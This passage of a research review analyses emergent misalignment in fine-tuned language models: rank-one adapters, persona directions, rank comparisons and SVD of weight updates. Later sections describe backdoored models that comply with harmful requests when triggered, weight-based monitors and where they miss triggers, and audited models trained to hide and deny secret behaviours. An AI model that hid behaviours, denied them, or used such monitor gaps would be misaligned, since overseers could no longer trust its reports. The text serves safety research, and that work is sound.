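A low cosine between an adapter's b and a misalignment direction is not good evidence that the adapter is narrow. In one run, Nadaf let the activations vary freely but prevented the two kinds of matrix that write to the residual stream from changing along the subspace of persona directions. General harm was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. So b can have almost nothing in common with the persona directions and still help to cause general misalignment, presumably because later layers convert what it writes.

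Nadaf intervened on several layers at once and studied only one model, so the study provides evidence about shared directions but not about a division between layers.

### Directions that depend on the dataset

Hunter's own results suggest separate mechanisms. Hunter compared steering vectors from six misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found three clusters. The first contained two models that different groups had trained on bad medical advice, and their vectors had a cosine of 0.85. The second contained the financial advice and extreme sports models, with a cosine of 0.75. The third, which Hunter calls stylistic, contained a model trained on profanity and one trained on malicious answers, with a cosine of 0.41. The average medical and stylistic vectors were 100.2 degrees apart (90 would mean they were unrelated), and the two clusters shared only 5.6% of their variance.

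The agreement between the two medical models is encouraging because different people trained them. The separation between clusters is harder to interpret, since Hunter trained both stylistic models and neither of the medical ones, so the gap might reflect the training method instead of the kind of harm. Hunter also took each vector from the layer where it worked best, which varied slightly between models. The draft's introduction describes a dominant shared component, but its results contradict this.

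Nearly perpendicular vectors can still affect the same behaviour. Hunter's stylistic vectors were 57% to 64% effective at steering another group's financial, sports and medical models, although that group's vectors were only 12% to 15% effective on Hunter's models. The first result would be surprising if perpendicular vectors meant independent mechanisms.

Li and colleagues also found a division, but theirs was between insecure code and medical advice. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the misalignment directions from medical and financial training had an average cosine of 0.77, whereas Hunter's similarities between clusters were near zero or negative. The direction from training on insecure code was unrelated to the medical one, with a cosine of −0.04. Format accounted for part of the difference. In a Qwen model, rewriting the bad medical advice as code without changing its content produced a direction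 whose cosine with the original was only 0.46.

The medical Olmo model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. A direction that seems general among several advice datasets may therefore fail on a dataset with another format, and removing it may even increase misalignment. Removing random directions for comparison would show whether the increase is specific to the insecure-code direction.

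The same study also complicates the distinction between "narrow" and "general" misalignment. Li and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship because it uses averages over groups of prompts and the best layer for each model, but the trend appeared across many layers.

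If harm fades gradually with distance from the training data, an adapter's effect may too, and whether it is labeled narrow or general may depend on which questions the researcher chose. An adapter trained on bad medical advice could look general on questions about diet and narrow on questions about code. Plotting the effect of each removal against distance would be better. Two separate groups should give clearly different curves, with the effect of N concentrated near the training data and the effect of G extending far beyond it.

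The evidence from Hunter and from Li and colleagues concerns whether models trained on different data share a direction. Neither study tested individual adapters or compared the roles of different layers. A shared direction is compatible with any division of work between layers, and layers could specialise in every model even if each dataset had its own direction.

### Repeating the division

A claim that particular layers carry narrow or general misalignment needs to be checked across training runs. One can label each adapter in one run as narrow or general, then use those labels to predict the effect of removing the adapters at the same layers in runs with other seeds. If both kinds of adapter appear in every run but in different layers, adapters do specialise, but the layer where each kind appears varies with the seed.

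Swapping adapters between models trained on different datasets is a stronger test than comparing their vectors. Suppose one model was trained on bad medical advice and another on bad financial advice, with adapters on the same matrices. Replacing the financial model's group G with the medical model's should leave both bad financial advice and general harm roughly unchanged. Replacing group N instead should turn bad financial advice into bad medical advice. If the swaps only weaken both narrow and general harm, the adapters probably depend on the others they were trained with. The datasets have to match in format and answer length, since Rao and colleagues found that a difference in length alone could make realignment look permanent.

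Repeating the test in other models may be difficult because not every model becomes broadly misaligned. A model that doesn't can't show whether the division holds, because it has no general harm for group G to carry. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with over 200 billion parameters. But Haseeb and Tahir got general harm rates of 27% to 35% from a 3-billion-parameter model on a larger set of questions, so the training data and the evaluation must matter as well as size. Rank may matter too, since Drake and Eberstadt, in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), found less broad misalignment and more of the narrow behaviour as adapter rank grew.

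## Carrying a rank-one reading over to larger fine-tunes

Most developers deploy models fine-tuned with higher-rank adapters on many matrices, or with updates to all the weights. Researchers study rank-one adapters partly as small stand-ins for these larger fine-tunes. But a larger fine-tune on the same data could differ in three ways, each of which needs its own evidence: it could behave differently, it could behave the same way but write in other directions, or it could spread the behaviour over so many directions that no single pair of vectors describes it.

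### How misalignment changes with rank

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* has the clearest comparison of behaviour across ranks. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code that contains no mention of its flaws. They put adapters on every linear layer, so even their rank-one fine-tune has hundreds of vector pairs. At each rank they sampled 800 answers to eight questions unrelated to code.

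| Rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

The prose column matters because the higher-rank models often replied with code, which would by itself lower the misalignment rate. Prose fell from about 80% of answers at rank one to 12% at rank 64. The 3.1% misalignment rate at rank 64 is therefore about three of roughly 96 prose answers. The drop from 15.8% is still too large for sampling error to explain, though each rank had only one training run.

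Full fine-tuning on the same data produced almost no general misalignment. In the main comparison, 0.3% of answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning, compared with 3.4% for rank-32 adapters, and the difference held across four seeds. Among coherent prose answers, at most 1.6% were misaligned after full fine-tuning at any learning rate or training length the researchers tried.

The adapters may have differed in scale as well as rank. Drake and Eberstadt used the rank-stabilised scale α/√r. If α stayed at the 64 they used elsewhere, the scale was 64 at rank one and 8 at rank 64. The lower coherence at rank one suggests that those adapters disturbed the model more in general. A rank-one run with a smaller scale would show how much of the trend is due to rank.

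Their own explanation is that a low-rank adapter can't fit a dedicated solution for insecure code, so training uses a misaligned persona the model already has instead. As evidence, they found that pushing activations towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. But it also lowered the loss on secure code, with a slope of −0.37, and adapters trained on secure code did not become misaligned. So the lower loss alone doesn't explain why training adopts the persona.

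The trend also depends on the model and the data. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment from insecure code stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. By contrast, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned at 32 billion parameters and 24% at 7 billion. The study has no low-rank adapters trained on medical advice, so it can't show how rank affects misalignment from that data.

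A rank-one adapter can therefore be a misleading substitute for a full fine-tune on insecure code. Someone could find a b vector that causes general misalignment in the 32-billion-parameter model and confirm it by ablation. Their explanation would be correct for the adapter, but the full fine-tune rarely shows that misalignment.

Other models show the opposite trend. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on sycophantic answers, insecure code and bad medical advice, with adapters on the query and value matrices. Pooled over models and datasets, misalignment rose from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. Full fine-tuning on two other harmful datasets gave misalignment rates of 17% to 37%. For Qwen2.5-7B on one of those two datasets, the rate was 12% to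 18% with rank-16 adapters and 28% to 34% with full fine-tuning.

The two studies used different models, data and matrices, so they don't directly contradict each other. Nghiem and colleagues' low-rank adapters may also have learned the training data less well in the same number of steps, which would reduce both narrow and general harm. When Rao and colleagues trained on risky financial advice, misalignment rose and fell similarly in their rank-one and rank-32 runs.

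A rank-one adapter may therefore overstate or understate the general misalignment of the larger fine-tune, and the only way to know is to train both. The fairest comparison of their general harm would use checkpoints with the same in-domain harm.

### Whether larger fine-tunes move the model the same way

Drake and Eberstadt computed a persona direction by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the average change in activations that each fine-tune caused. It was 0.17 at rank one, 0.11 at rank 32, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning, so the full fine-tune moved the model slightly away from the persona.

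The negative sign probably has little to do with insecure code, since full fine-tuning averaged −0.073 on insecure code and −0.065 on secure code over four seeds. The researchers also took the persona direction from models with rank-32 adapters, which makes a match with adapters more likely. Even at rank one, a cosine of 0.17 means the persona direction accounts for only about 3% of the change's squared length. The comparison does not show whether the other 97% carries over to larger fine-tunes.

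Nghiem and colleagues found much closer agreement. They measured how each fine-tune changed the model along seven directions for traits such as honesty and harmlessness. On the harmful datasets, the changes from rank-16 adapters and full fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91, with a median of 0.98. But this measure is too coarse to show a shared mechanism, because on Llama and Gemma, training on harmless maths problems moved the model in almost the same direction by this measure as training on bad medical advice, and only the size of the change differed.

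Neither comparison involves a particular b vector. For an adapter on a down or attention-output matrix, a more direct test is to stop the larger fine-tune from writing along b. If ΔW is the larger fine-tune's change to that matrix and b has length one, the edited change is

ΔW − b bᵀΔW

If general harm falls more than it does for random directions, the larger fine-tune depends on b. If it doesn't fall, other layers may still produce the same effect in a different way. Nadaf's model became just as misaligned when its weights couldn't change along the persona directions.

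### Writing a larger update as a sum of pairs

One can also start from the larger fine-tune and look for rank-one parts inside it. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any weight change as a sum of rank-one adapters in order of strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v acts as an A vector and each u as a B vector. Both have length one, and σ is the strength of the pair. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 pairs per matrix, while a full fine-tune can have thousands. The first pair gives the rank-one approximation to ΔW with the smallest squared error.

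SVD makes all the u vectors perpendicular to one another, and all the v vectors too. Behaviours have no reason to be arranged like that. Suppose an update contains two equally strong behaviours, one that detects (1, 0) and writes (1, 0), and one that detects (0, 1) and writes (0.6, 0.8). The matrix has rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), and SVD splits it into

- a pair of strength 1.26 that detects (0.71, 0.71) and writes (0.89, 0.45)
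- a pair of strength 0.63 that detects (0.71, −0.71) and writes (0.45, −0.89)

The first pair responds to either trigger and writes a blend of the two outputs. The second responds to the difference between the triggers. The two pairs add up exactly to the full update, but neither matches one of the original behaviours. If the first behaviour were ten times stronger, the first pair would recover it almost perfectly. The second pair would then write roughly (0, 1), the other behaviour's output without the part it shares with the first.

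The order of the pairs can also mislead. Pairs are sorted by how much they change the weights, but even a pair near the top has little effect if the model's inputs rarely point along its v.

Mixed directions also occur in real models, though not necessarily for this reason. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) applied SVD to the difference between the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version. They collected ten texts from one extreme of the second direction of an attention-output matrix. Two of them, including the most extreme, were about Chinese politics. The other eight included programming help, Japanese translation and a question about the First World War.

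### Cutting an update down to its first pair

Whether the first pair is enough seems to depend on the kind of training. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the first pair of each matrix's update and rescaled it to the size of the whole update. For models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, this preserved an average of 99.17% of reasoning performance. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which uses written example answers, needed more pairs.

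The 99% figure overstates how much of the gain from training is kept, because Cai and colleagues divide the cut model's accuracy by the fully trained model's accuracy. If training raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, a cut model at 79.2% would score 99% on this measure but would have kept 96% of the gain, which is still a lot for one pair of vectors per matrix.

*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) reports a similar split between supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides training on text the student wrote. For on-policy distillation, keeping the top 1% of pairs, again rescaled, recovered 120% and 115% of the gain on two mathematics tests. The same cut substantially degraded a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, 1% is about 41 pairs, so even the successful result used far more than the single pair in a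 rank-one description.

These results are discouraging because the emergent misalignment experiments described here mostly use supervised fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt applied the cut to their full fine-tune on bad medical advice, keeping between 1 and 256 pairs per matrix. General misalignment rose steadily with the number of pairs until it was close to the full fine-tune's rate, which means that much of the behaviour came from pairs beyond the first.

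A behaviour can be easy to learn with a rank-one adapter even if a full fine-tune spreads it over many vector pairs. Training at rank one searches for a solution that works with one pair per matrix, whereas cutting a full update down to rank one keeps only part of a solution that could use many pairs.

### Monitoring many directions at once

*Watch the Weights* keeps more of the update, taking the 20 strongest u vectors from the change in every attention-output and down matrix. Zhong and Raghunathan run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine between each u and the residual stream. They then flag any text with a token whose cosine falls outside the recorded range for any u. If the n recorded conversations are typical, a new one falls outside the range for a given direction with probability 2/n, so the false-alarm rate for t directions is at most about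 2t/n.

They tested this on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests only when a trigger is present.

| How the model was trained | Triggered answers flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| LoRA, any one of three triggers | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 93% to 100% | about 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |

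Zhong and Raghunathan blame the weak result on trigger words such as "2024" that are common in ordinary conversations. But when they repeated the experiment with rare words, the share of flagged answers rose only to 70%, so common trigger words can't be the whole explanation.

The method did much better than its baselines on the five models trained by reinforcement learning, where it flagged 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts. One baseline, which flags prompts on which the two models' activations differ by an unusual amount, caught 11.5% to 97.4%. BEAT, which looks only at the model's outputs, caught 0.3% to 32% with a false-alarm rate of 2%. On three models trained to forget a subject, such as Harry Potter, *Watch the Weights* flagged 36% to 95% of answers about that subject.

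These are good results for a monitor but weak evidence that each direction has a readable meaning. In a 32-layer model, the method monitors over a thousand directions, and any of them can trigger an alert. In one of the poisoned models, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest was the twelfth in its matrix, so reducing that update to rank one would have discarded it.

### Asking a reduced model about itself

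The 2026 auditing experiment that reduced larger adapters to rank one mainly used AuditBench, a set of 56 LoRA fine-tunes covering 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The models had also learned to deny these behaviours. The researchers asked each reduced model 15 general questions that invited it to describe any odd habits. GPT-5 then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour from the answers, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

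The audits succeeded 85% to 98% of the time for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% of the time for models that had learned it from example conversations. Ordinary prompting finds the behaviour in about 40% of the models trained on conversations, so the cut didn't help there. Averaged over all the models, the cut beat the benchmark's other auditing tools, which don't need access to the original model.

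The gap between the two groups probably has a lot to do with how well the models could describe themselves. Before they learned to deny anything, the models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and those trained on conversations 10.5%. Removing the denial can't reveal a description the model never learned. The audit also scores a model's self-reports, so it doesn't show that the first pair produces the behaviour.

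The researchers suggest that the first pair holds the hidden behaviour and the later pairs hold the denial, but they haven't verified this. Removing only the first pair would be a good test, because the behaviour should then disappear while the denial remains. Shrinking the whole adapter would show whether any weakening of the update is enough to make the model confess.

They chose the cut because most of the matrices they examined had one dominant pair, with a stable rank between 1 and 2. The stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, so a matrix with a single pair has a stable rank of 1. A matrix with a low stable rank can still contain more than one behaviour, as in the worked example above, which has two equally strong behaviours and a stable rank of 1.25.

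A high stable rank is a more useful warning. The rank-one cut failed on the model trained to exploit 52 biases, which had much higher stable ranks than the AuditBench models. The investigator identified three biases out of a possible ten with either two or three pairs per matrix.
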